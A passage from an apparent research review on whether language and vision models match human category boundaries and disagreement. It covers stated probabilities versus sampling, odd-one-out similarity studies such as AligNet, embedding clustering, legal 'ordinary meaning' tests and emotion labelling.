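Token probabilities are the most direct source. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer begins. Commercial providers often reveal probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, if any. Without that access, the researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers. For one-word answers, this should reproduce the token probabilities if the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is 1. At 0.7, a common choice, a probability of 0.8 becomes about 0.88. Sampling also adds error. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*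 (2025) drew five answers per question, which gives a probability of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.22. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the final token probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the researcher can measure the full spread only by running the model repeatedly.

The researcher can also ask the model to state percentages in its reply, such as the share of people who would call a rug furniture.

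These methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from the stated bias, although the models could write out a realistic sequence of 30 flips. On survey questions, GPT-4's average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.55 when measured by its token probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over all the options would have given a distance of 0.36, so GPT-4 did better than this baseline by the first two methods and worse by the third.

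Those models are now old, but later work has mostly found the same pattern. Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated sampling in 120 settings, using open models of up to 70 billion parameters. On the items that most divided people, stated percentages came closer to the share of people who chose each label in 98% of the settings. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The comparison was somewhat unfair to sampling, because the prompt asked for the most likely human label, which encourages the same answer every time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a Llama model's answers hardly varied when it repeatedly named one flight destination at a time, but it listed about 35 destinations when asked once for a distribution.

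*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, on news sentences and hate speech. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the models' stated probabilities were closer to human votes than their single most probable labels were. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human votes was 0.13 with the stated probabilities and 0.26 with the label alone.

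There are exceptions. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models did better when stating a distribution, but models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages. Wan and colleagues, who needed only one rating per description, got consistent results from token probabilities and written answers.

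Related research measures how confident models are that their answers are correct, and its results are less settled. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence did worse under a stricter evaluation, while token probabilities held steady. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that either can look better, even for the same answers, depending on how the comparison is measured. Confidence in being correct also differs from the share of people who agree. A model could correctly report 100% confidence that most people will call a rug furniture, but that figure would not show that four in ten people would disagree.

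Stated percentages raise a similar problem for tests of concept boundaries. They are the model's estimates of what people would say, whereas token probabilities and sampled answers come from the model's own use of the word. A model can estimate that 60% of people call a rug furniture and still answer "yes" every time someone asks whether a rug is furniture. Even if that estimate matches a survey, it is a poor guide to how the model will classify rugs.

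## What do odd-one-out judgments show about category boundaries?

Asking whether a rug is furniture tests how a person or a model uses the word "furniture", whereas an odd-one-out task avoids category words. Someone who sees pictures of a chair, a rug and a dog, and picks the dog as the odd one out, has in effect treated the chair and the rug as the most similar pair. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how similar people find any two objects, and then check whether a model treats the same pairs as similar. They call the degree of match representational alignment.

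The standard collection of these judgments, THINGS, has photographs of 1,854 objects and about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. The photographs make more than a billion possible triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them, and each triplet in the main collection has only one person's answer. To measure agreement, the THINGS researchers also had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025) calculate in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that one person's choice matched the most common choice of the other 29 in 67.8% of cases, which puts the noise ceiling for THINGS at about two thirds. Guessing would match it about a third of the time.

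### From similarities to choices

Vision models represent a picture as an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers. Suppose a model uses just two numbers, one for how much an object belongs in a living room and one for how prominent its legs are. A chair gets (2, 1), a rug (1, 0) and a dog (0, 1). A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The chair and the rug score 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, the chair and the dog score 1, and the rug and the dog score 0.

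A formula known as the softmax turns the three similarities into a probability for each choice:

P(a is the odd one out) = e^(S(b,c)/T) ÷ (e^(S(a,b)/T) + e^(S(a,c)/T) + e^(S(b,c)/T))

S(b,c) is the similarity of the two items left when a is removed, and T is the temperature. With T at 1, the model picks the dog 67% of the time, the rug 24% and the chair 9%. With T at 2, it picks them 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the model less consistent but does not change its most likely answer.

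A table of these similarities, with a row and a column for each object, is called a representational similarity matrix. For THINGS, it covers about 1.7 million distinct pairs of objects. Researchers compare two systems by correlating their matrices, often using only the order of the pairs when ranked by similarity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) explains that this method compares the relations within each system, so it needs no mapping from one system's numbers to the other's. Researchers can therefore compare a neural network with a group of people, who have no embeddings to inspect.

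Suppose a second model doubles the values for legs, so that the chair is (2, 2), the rug (1, 0) and the dog (0, 2). The similarity between the chair and the dog is now 4, while that between the chair and the rug is still 2, so the model usually picks the rug as the odd one out. The rank correlation between the two models' similarity matrices is 0.5.

### Training models on human similarity

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared many vision models on THINGS. Each model was scored first with its own similarities and again after fitting a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in an embedding to match human choices as closely as possible. Fitting improved the scores substantially, according to Avitan and Golan, and two quite different models did best, one trained to match images with text and the other to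 classify images. The comparison also suggested that a model's training data and training task mattered much more than its architecture.

Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old. The similarities recovered from these choices depended on properties people could interpret, such as being related to animals, and aligned strongly with human judgments of similarity.

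Vision models that have not been fitted to human judgments can disagree with people even when people agree with one another. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

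To correct this, a team including Lampinen and Greff developed a training method called AligNet, described in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). They began with SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images paired with text. Because each THINGS triplet had only one human answer, they used a statistical model to estimate what share of people would choose each picture, then fitted a linear transformation of SigLIP's embeddings to those shares. A penalty limited how much the transformation changed the model's existing similarities. The transformed model, which they call the teacher, matched 61.7% of human choices in the test data, up from 44.2% for the original model.

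Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to produce a much larger set of judgments. They took about 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labelled classes, and grouped them into 500 clusters by their similarity according to the teacher. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probability for every possible choice and collected no human judgments.

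In the last step, distillation, the researchers trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This changed the students' internal settings throughout, although another penalty limited the changes. The students matched human choices on 35% to 51% of THINGS triplets before distillation and 59% to 63% afterwards.

Using a teacher model seems to have been worthwhile. In the 2024 preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, two students trained directly on THINGS overfitted its 1,854 pictures. They did worse on THINGS itself than students trained with AligNet, and in almost every setting they became worse than the original models at recognizing ImageNet classes from a single example.

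### Three kinds of triplet

The team also collected a new dataset, Levels, in which 473 people judged triplets of ImageNet pictures, with five people judging each triplet. Coarse triplets showed pictures from three different categories, fine triplets showed pictures from a single category, and class-boundary triplets showed two pictures from one category and one from another.

| Triplets | Human reliability | Original models | After AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
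|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61% |
| Fine | 66% | 41–63% | 59–63% | 61% |
| Class-boundary | 89% | 70–94% | 93–94% | 90% |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets. Before AligNet, ViT-L, a student model trained to classify ImageNet pictures, had the best score on class-boundary triplets (94%) and the worst on coarse ones (35%, which is close to guessing). It could identify pictures of the same class, but its similarities between classes matched human judgments almost not at all. In a smaller classifier of the same type, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits, which shared their texture, colour or background. After AligNet, they lay closer to other animals.

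Some models already contain the information needed for coarse odd-one-out judgments. Fitting a linear transformation to a small version of SigLIP, without distillation, raised its coarse score from 47% to 68%, as high as AligNet did. The same method raised ViT-L's score only to 42%, while AligNet raised it to 69%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, also fell short of the AligNet students on coarse triplets. More capable models have appeared since. Still, Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, found that 12 widely used embedding models, which search and recommendation systems use to find related items, agreed only partly with people. They asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar. Because they paired the words at random, some comparisons may have had no obvious answer for people either.

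A model's score in the table is how often it matched the majority of all five people, whereas human reliability is how often one person matched the majority of the other four. The students' scores above human reliability therefore do not show that they matched human judgments better than a person would.

The highest score a model could reach may be much higher than human reliability. Suppose that in every coarse triplet 70% of the population favours one picture and the rest split evenly between the other two. With five people per triplet, human reliability would be about 62%, as it was in Levels, but a model that always picked the population's favourite would match the majority of the five about 89% of the time. This limit would be lower if some triplets were unanimous and others were evenly split, but the students' 66% to 69% may still be well below it.

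### Are the class-boundary triplets borderline cases?

Human reliability of 89% on class-boundary triplets suggests that most of them contain no borderline case, as expected from how the team built them. They grouped the ImageNet classes into 717 broader categories, so that the many dog breeds would count as one, and sampled categories at random. Two pictures came from the same class and the third from a different category, so a typical triplet might show two beagles and a teapot. To identify participants who weren't paying attention, the team used 16 class-boundary triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed.

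People also answered these triplets faster, in a median of 2.0 seconds, versus 3.1 seconds for fine triplets and 3.3 for coarse ones. Some of the remaining disagreement may have been unrelated to categories, because the instructions let people judge by appearance as well as meaning. For example, someone might separate two pictures of beagles because one is in black and white.

People disagreed far more about coarse and fine triplets, but their disagreements were mostly not about category membership. Lampinen and Greff's example of an unclear triplet shows lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. It is clear what each picture shows, but choosing the odd one out is hard because none of the three is much like the others. Levels therefore contains many triplets that divide people and many that test category membership, but probably few that do both.

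The team also compared the student models' uncertainty, measured as the entropy of each model's three choice probabilities, with how long people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the original models' uncertainty was barely related to response times, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After AligNet, the correlations were about 0.5 according to the published article, or about 0.4 according to the preprint's supplement. On class-boundary triplets, the correlations were already between 0.21 and 0.43 before AligNet.

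This is evidence that the same triplets are hard for the students and for people. People were slower on triplets they disagreed about more, but within each type of triplet the correlation between response time and disagreement was only 0.33 to 0.44. A student could therefore predict which triplets slow people down and still be wrong about how people's answers split.

### What AligNet did for new tasks

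Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the students had improved at ordinary recognition tasks. In one-shot learning, a simple classifier gets a single labelled picture of each class and uses a student's embeddings to sort the other pictures. The team tried this with four models on ten datasets, and AligNet improved 32 of the 40 results. One of the largest gains was on a dataset of pet breeds, where the accuracy of one student, DINOv2, rose by a factor of 2.7.

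AligNet also improved the results of every type of model on all four BREEDS benchmarks, in which the test pictures come from different subgroups than the training pictures. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. AligNet also improved results by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people can recognize but models tend to get wrong.

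These results are encouraging for concept extrapolation, but only for novel cases that are clear to people, such as whether a poodle is a dog. The cases are also only partly novel, because BREEDS takes its pictures from ImageNet, which also supplied the pictures for AligNet's triplets. The final classifier was not trained on poodles as examples of dogs, but the network that produces the embeddings was probably trained on many pictures of them.

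It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human judgments. The team trained another set of students with a teacher that had never been fitted to THINGS, and on one-shot tasks these students improved nearly as much as the AligNet students. The preprint attributes most of the one-shot gains to the teacher model and the distillation method. Adding human judgments gave a small but consistent further advantage. On BREEDS, the evidence for a human contribution is suggestive but not firm. Even SigLIP-So400m, the model behind the teacher, improved after training on AligNet, and some students outperformed it on one of the benchmarks.

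Training on human judgments had a clearer effect on the similarities themselves. The team found 200 pairs of pictures on which two versions of one student model, trained with and without human judgments, disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the version trained on human judgments and at −0.12 with those in the other. Every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that the first version treated as similar.

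Performance did not improve on every test. SigLIP got slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic renditions such as sketches. Its successor, SigLIP2, barely improved on tests with unusual pictures and sometimes lost accuracy. How much other systems would generalize better if they agreed more closely with people is a separate question.

### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

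Researchers often use odd-one-out data to decide which of several models is most like people. Avitan and Golan used 20 vision models to test whether the usual method can do this. After fitting, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the real THINGS data, and no single model did significantly better than the others. Nobody knows which of them, if any, most resembles human perception, so researchers cannot use real data to check whether the method picks the right one.

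Avitan and Golan therefore replaced people with simulated judges. They fitted one of the 20 models to the THINGS choices and adjusted its temperature until its choices were as variable as people's. They then randomly sampled one choice from the model for each triplet in a set. Next, they fitted all 20 models from scratch to those choices and checked which best predicted choices about pictures left out of the fitting. If the method works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best.

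They repeated this 30 times for each of the 20 models, using between 50 and 4.2 million training triplets. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The method identified it in less than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand triplets, less than half with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million.

The method often picked one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, when another model had produced the answers. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the success rate levelled off at around 70%. They also tried an easier test, whether the model picked had the same kind of training as the one that produced the answers, such as training on labelled images or on images with text. The method got this right only 73.7% of the time.

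Fitting models to human choices can make the models harder to tell apart, as the two toy models of the chair, the rug and the dog show. Before fitting, the first usually picks the dog as the odd one out and the second usually picks the rug, so a few dozen human choices would favour one model over the other. A linear transformation can halve the second model's numbers for legs, which makes the two embeddings identical, and then no amount of odd-one-out data about these objects could separate them. Real models do not become identical, but fitting moves them all towards the same human pattern, and the randomness in the answers hides the small differences that remain.

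This explains why models become hard to tell apart, but not why the wrong model would systematically predict the answers better. Avitan and Golan found that models were harder to identify if fitting them to people had changed their similarities a lot. A plausible reason is that when such a model is refitted to predict its own earlier answers, it starts from its original embeddings and has to relearn a large change from noisy data, while a model that was closer to people from the outset has less to learn. Models whose fitted embeddings used many dimensions were also harder to identify. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters did not help, so differences in that number were not the cause.

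A stricter method compares the models without fitting. Avitan and Golan found that restricting or dropping the transformation made the source easier to identify but lowered the models' accuracy on real human choices. An unfitted comparison can be unfair because it cannot distinguish a model that weights the features differently from one that lacks a feature. The second toy model, for example, has the same two features as the first but gives a different answer because it weights them differently.

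Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, make the same point about real models. They had several models, including GPT-4o, rate the similarity of 360 pictures of rocks, then worked out which dimensions would explain the ratings. After they rotated and rescaled GPT-4o's dimensions to match people's, the two sets correlated at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. Models and people can share features like these and still weight them differently when they judge similarity.

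This does not undermine AligNet's results on new tasks, which do not depend on identifying the most human-like model. But it does mean that a high odd-one-out score after fitting is weak evidence that the model resembled people before fitting. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulations, because human perception is not one of the candidate models. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing triplets on which the models disagree, which should distinguish them better than random triplets.

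### Similarity depends on context

People's judgments of how similar two objects are depend on what else they are looking at, but so far each pair has had only one similarity score. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the same pictures alongside a deer, they picked the canoe, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

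Born and colleagues built a model in which the context changes how much each feature counts. Suppose the features are "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the cart at (1, 1) and the canoe at (0, 1). The cart has a similarity of 1 to both of the others, so the dog and the canoe are equally likely to be the odd one out. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight on "animal", the similarity of the dog and the cart rises to 2. The softmax formula gives the canoe a 67% chance of being the odd one out and the dog 24%. In the real model, a small neural network computes the weights from the context picture.

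Born and colleagues tested a context-sensitive transformation on choices by people who had seen a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned these choices into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with an unchosen one, which they treated as the odd one out. Three models already aligned with AligNet matched 57% to 58% of these choices. A fitted transformation that ignored the central picture raised this to about 59% or 60%, and the version that took the central picture into account reached 67% to 69%.

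The gain is large, but it does not quite show that similarities shift with context. People in the original experiment compared each picture with the one in the centre. When that was a deer, a model with fixed similarities could also have rejected the canoe by picking out the picture least like the deer. The versions without context were not given the central picture, and Born and colleagues did not test a fixed-similarity model that was. They acknowledge the related weakness that two pictures may both resemble the central one without being especially similar to each other.

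Older psychological research found that similarity depends on context, and in an odd-one-out task the third object provides some of that context. When a chair and a dog appear with a rug, the legs they share stand out, but when they appear with a horse, the difference between furniture and animals stands out instead. A single similarity score for the chair and the dog averages over these third objects, so two systems could have the same score and still respond quite differently to a particular context. This matters for category boundaries because they can also shift with context, as Braisby and Franks found for the word "egg".

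### The same similarities with different boundaries

Two people could agree perfectly about how similar objects are, in every context, and still disagree about a category's boundary, because they can use different cut-offs. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a chair a similarity of 0.9 to their prototype of furniture, a rug 0.5 and a door mat 0.2. If Ann counts anything above 0.4 as furniture and Ben anything above 0.6, they will agree about the chair and the door mat but disagree about the rug.

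Odd-one-out questions would not reveal a disagreement between a person and a model over whether a rug is furniture. Shown a chair, a table and a rug, both would pick the rug, because it is the least like the other two whether or not it counts as furniture. Shown a chair, a rug and a cucumber, both would pick the cucumber. Because the task always forces a choice, the answer never shows whether the remaining two items belong to the same category.

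More triplets would not help either, because the softmax formula depends only on the differences between the similarities in a triplet. Adding 0.2 to every similarity would leave every choice unchanged, but it would raise the rug's similarity from 0.5 to 0.7, above Ben's threshold. Odd-one-out data therefore cannot determine the level of similarity at which a category ends.

If two people judge similarity the same way, there are fewer ways they can disagree about a category's boundary. If Ann and Ben both decide by resemblance to the same prototype, asking each of them about a few objects would be enough to locate their thresholds. But people do not always decide by resemblance alone, as Hampton found when students judged whether whales are fish.

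The rock experiment illustrates how much a researcher must add to similarity to predict categories. Sanders and colleagues used their similarity spaces to predict how people who had learned ten categories of igneous rock would classify 120 pictures. Their model compares each new rock with stored examples, so they had to supply the category of each example. They also fitted three settings to people's actual classifications: how quickly similarity fades with distance, how strongly people favour the more likely category, and how often they guess.

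The first of these settings, the rate c at which similarity fades with distance, can change a boundary considerably on its own. The model calculates similarity as e^(−c × distance). Suppose a rock is at a distance of 1 from the only example of one category and 2 from the only example of another. Without the other two settings, the model assigns the rock to the nearer category 73% of the time if c is 1 and 95% of the time if c is 3. Two systems with the same distances between rocks could therefore have boundaries with very different slopes.

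Once the settings were fitted, GPT-4o's similarity space predicted people's classifications better than a space built from human similarity ratings, perhaps because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. So a model's similarities can be very useful for predicting where people draw boundaries, as long as researchers also ask people which rocks belong together.

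## Do language models draw category boundaries where people do?

Language models also turn words into embeddings, so researchers can check whether words with similar embeddings belong to the same human category. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* with 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The items came from three classic psychology studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They tested more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi, Mistral and OLMo with up to 72 billion parameters, older models such as BERT and GPT-2, and Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models. They could not test GPT-5 or Claude because the developers do not release the embeddings.

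Shani and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups items around central points, to sort each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model scored above chance, and scores at the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or outscored models a hundred times larger.

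They also measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, although BERT reached 0.38. These embeddings came from the input layer, which represents a word before the model has processed any context. The deeper layers that grouped the items best gave even lower correlations. Neither measurement shows how a model would answer if asked how typical a penguin is of birds.

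Shani and colleagues argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better:

score = complexity + spread

Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight items form two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, so complexity is 1 bit. If each item has its own group, complexity is 3 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group. The k-means groups got lower combined totals than the human categories in every comparison. However, k-means is designed to make spread small, and people did not form their categories that way, so the result may reflect the algorithm more than any difference between models and people.

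### Why clustering does not test membership

Shani and colleagues conclude from the clustering that models capture the boundaries of human categories. But k-means puts every item in exactly one group, so the clustering shows only whether a rug lies closer to furniture than to the other categories, such as birds or fruit, and not whether it counts as furniture.

The score also treats all misplaced items alike. Suppose a model sorts two categories of 50 items each and puts five pieces of furniture in the wrong group. The adjusted mutual information is about 0.76 whether those five are chairs and tables or rugs and bookends. The psychologists' lists also include some poor examples of their categories, such as bats under birds and sticking plasters under clothing. A model that kept bats apart from birds, as most people would, could get a lower score.

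A direct test would ask the model McCloskey and Glucksberg's yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a rug furniture?", and compare its share of "yes" answers with people's for each item. The informative items would be those for which between 5% and 95% of people's answers were "yes". Plotting the model's answers against typicality, as Hampton did with the students' answers, would show the position and slope of its boundary. If the model's curve had the same midpoint as the students' but a steeper slope, its majority answer would match theirs on every item, but its answers would understate how much the students disagreed.

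### Ordinary meaning in court

Lawyers have produced something close to this test. American judges often interpret a statute or contract by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In the recent case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the word, and suggested that because they are trained on so much everyday writing, they could predict how people ordinarily use words.

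*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes that other researchers had written from real policies. In one, the reader has to decide whether a damaged GPS device is an accessory under a policy that covers a car and its accessories. In an earlier study, about 30 people per dispute had answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". The 2025 study put the disputes to 15 models: eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions each of OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and one each of Ministral 8B, GPT-2 and GPT-4. It took each model's verdict from the probabilities of its first token.

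Each question had nine wordings. The variations included putting "no" before "yes", asking whether the loss was *not* covered, asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offering options A and B. At least one wording reversed the verdict in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes, but under all nine in only five disputes.

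Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. The study did not test the nine wordings on people, so it is unclear how much more consistent they would have been. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases. If a model's verdict depends on the wording, it has no single boundary to compare with people's, and a lawyer could keep rewording the question until the answer suited the client.

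Agreement with people was moderate at best. Under each model's most favourable wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered, and those of the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama accounted for 52%. No other model exceeded 27%. With a cut-off tuned to the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

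GPT-4's probabilities were also too extreme. Purushothama and colleagues fitted a line showing that when GPT-4 gave a 0% probability that a loss was covered, about 30% of people on average said it was covered. When GPT-4 gave a 100% probability, a little under 20% of people on average did not say the loss was covered. Some of its other errors were plain misjudgments. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracks and leaks paint, and the policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 gave "covered" a high probability, but only 17% of people chose that answer.

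Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument rested on the amount of text in the training data. More heavily trained models do better. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, summarise that study and a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, and report that state-of-the-art commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. The commercial models' answers also correlate somewhat with people's, but are still sometimes implausible. Schneider worked on both studies, and the summary does not name the newer models or give their scores.

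In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models asked about negligence, consent and contracts responded to the same considerations as lay people, even where lay people depart from legal doctrine. But the size of the effects often differed. For example, social norms influenced the models' judgments of negligence more than people's.

### What counts as reasonable?

Many legal boundaries are amounts. A landlord must give reasonable notice before entering a flat, for example, but "reasonable" does not specify a number of hours. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked roughly 250 people what amount would be reasonable in 25 such situations, and another 250 what amount would be ideal. They also asked 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI each "reasonable" question 20 times.

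The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but their distribution differed significantly from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. In most cases the difference was modest. Some of the larger gaps favoured governments or companies:

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
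| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

A model may sometimes be recalling a legal rule rather than judging what is reasonable. US law, for example, generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone who has been ordered to leave.

The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours when asked about a landlord's notice, while people's answers varied more and tended to be higher. If each answer is the shortest notice the respondent would accept, 30 hours would probably meet almost every model's minimum but only some people's. Patel and colleagues say the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. But of the 22 questions for which they list a typical deviation from the median, the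 models' answers were more tightly clustered than people's on 13 and less tightly clustered on five. On the detention of immigrants, for example, the models' answers typically deviated from their median by 60 days and people's by eight.

People also disagree with one another about where category boundaries lie. Across the 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with degrees than to those of other respondents.

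### Emotion categories

Guilt and shame, or annoyance and anger, are at least as hard to separate as furniture and other objects. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since revised to include newer models, researchers at Pennsylvania State University prepared 270 everyday scenarios, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions. They asked people and models to imagine being in the situation and feeling the named emotion, then to rate the experience on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The 72 participants, all in the United States, rated 30 scenarios each. The eight models were o4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Phi 4, Muse Glimmer 30B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1.

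The 17 ratings make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud. All eight models produced clouds that were tighter and further apart than people's. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess the emotion from the ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, among the newest models, had the tightest and most widely separated clouds, so the gap may not close as models improve.

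Noise might explain part of this difference, because each human point averages fewer than four people's ratings, and random error blurs the clouds of points. The researchers report that the difference remained after they controlled for that noise. It also remained when they removed the emotion's name, which people had seen, from the models' prompts.

Each scenario in this experiment came with its emotion already named, so the experiment measured how uniform and distinct the emotions are, but nobody had to decide whether a doubtful case was guilt or shame. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, came closer to testing such decisions. They took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each given one or more of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). They then had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B label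 each comment 40 times, and compared the share of people who chose each label with the share of model runs that did.

The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59. So few people labelled each comment that even a perfect model would have scored above zero. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model that other researchers had trained on labelled comments from the same collection, scored 0.30. Some of the 2,000 comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, which would make its score artificially low.

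Much of the gap remained on clear cases. On comments where all the human labellers agreed, the four language models still diverged from them by 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four used the disapproval label 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, which suggests that their concept of disapproval was broader. All four did best on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude, and worst on those that a reader has to infer, such as approval and realization.

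Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to its frequent choice of "neutral", a cautious answer that avoided large errors, rather than to a better understanding of how people judge emotions.

### The same hard cases, a different split

Inoshita and colleagues also found that the models were only slightly more uncertain about the comments that divided people. The rank correlation between the entropy of people's labels and the entropy of a model's labels was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

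*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives a more favourable picture. Nakamura, Tan and Yean took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains moral rhetoric, and labelled 100 texts for each. They gave the same written rules to 13 models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

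Two models picked at random would label a text differently about 8% of the time when the three researchers agreed on its label, and about 25% of the time when the researchers disagreed. Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions rather than the texts. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and explicit guidance on mixed cases, chance-corrected agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse. Hampton's students had kept disagreeing when he gave them a purpose for classifying vegetables or tools, but a purpose doesn't specify how to classify mixed cases.

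These two studies can both be right, because a model can be least certain about the same items as people without reproducing how people split over them. Suppose 98% of people call a chair furniture, 80% a television and 60% a rug, while a model answers "yes" 100%, 97% and 94% of the time. The model, like people, is most certain about the chair and least certain about the rug. But only 6% of its answers reject the rug as furniture, compared with 40% of people's.

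The studies also measured different kinds of disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly, whereas Nakamura and colleagues mainly compared 13 models with one another. If nine of those models always labelled a text "moral rhetoric" and four never did, comparing them would show that the text was doubtful, but sampling any one of them repeatedly would not. However, Nakamura and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single model can also identify disputed texts, though how well depends on the model.

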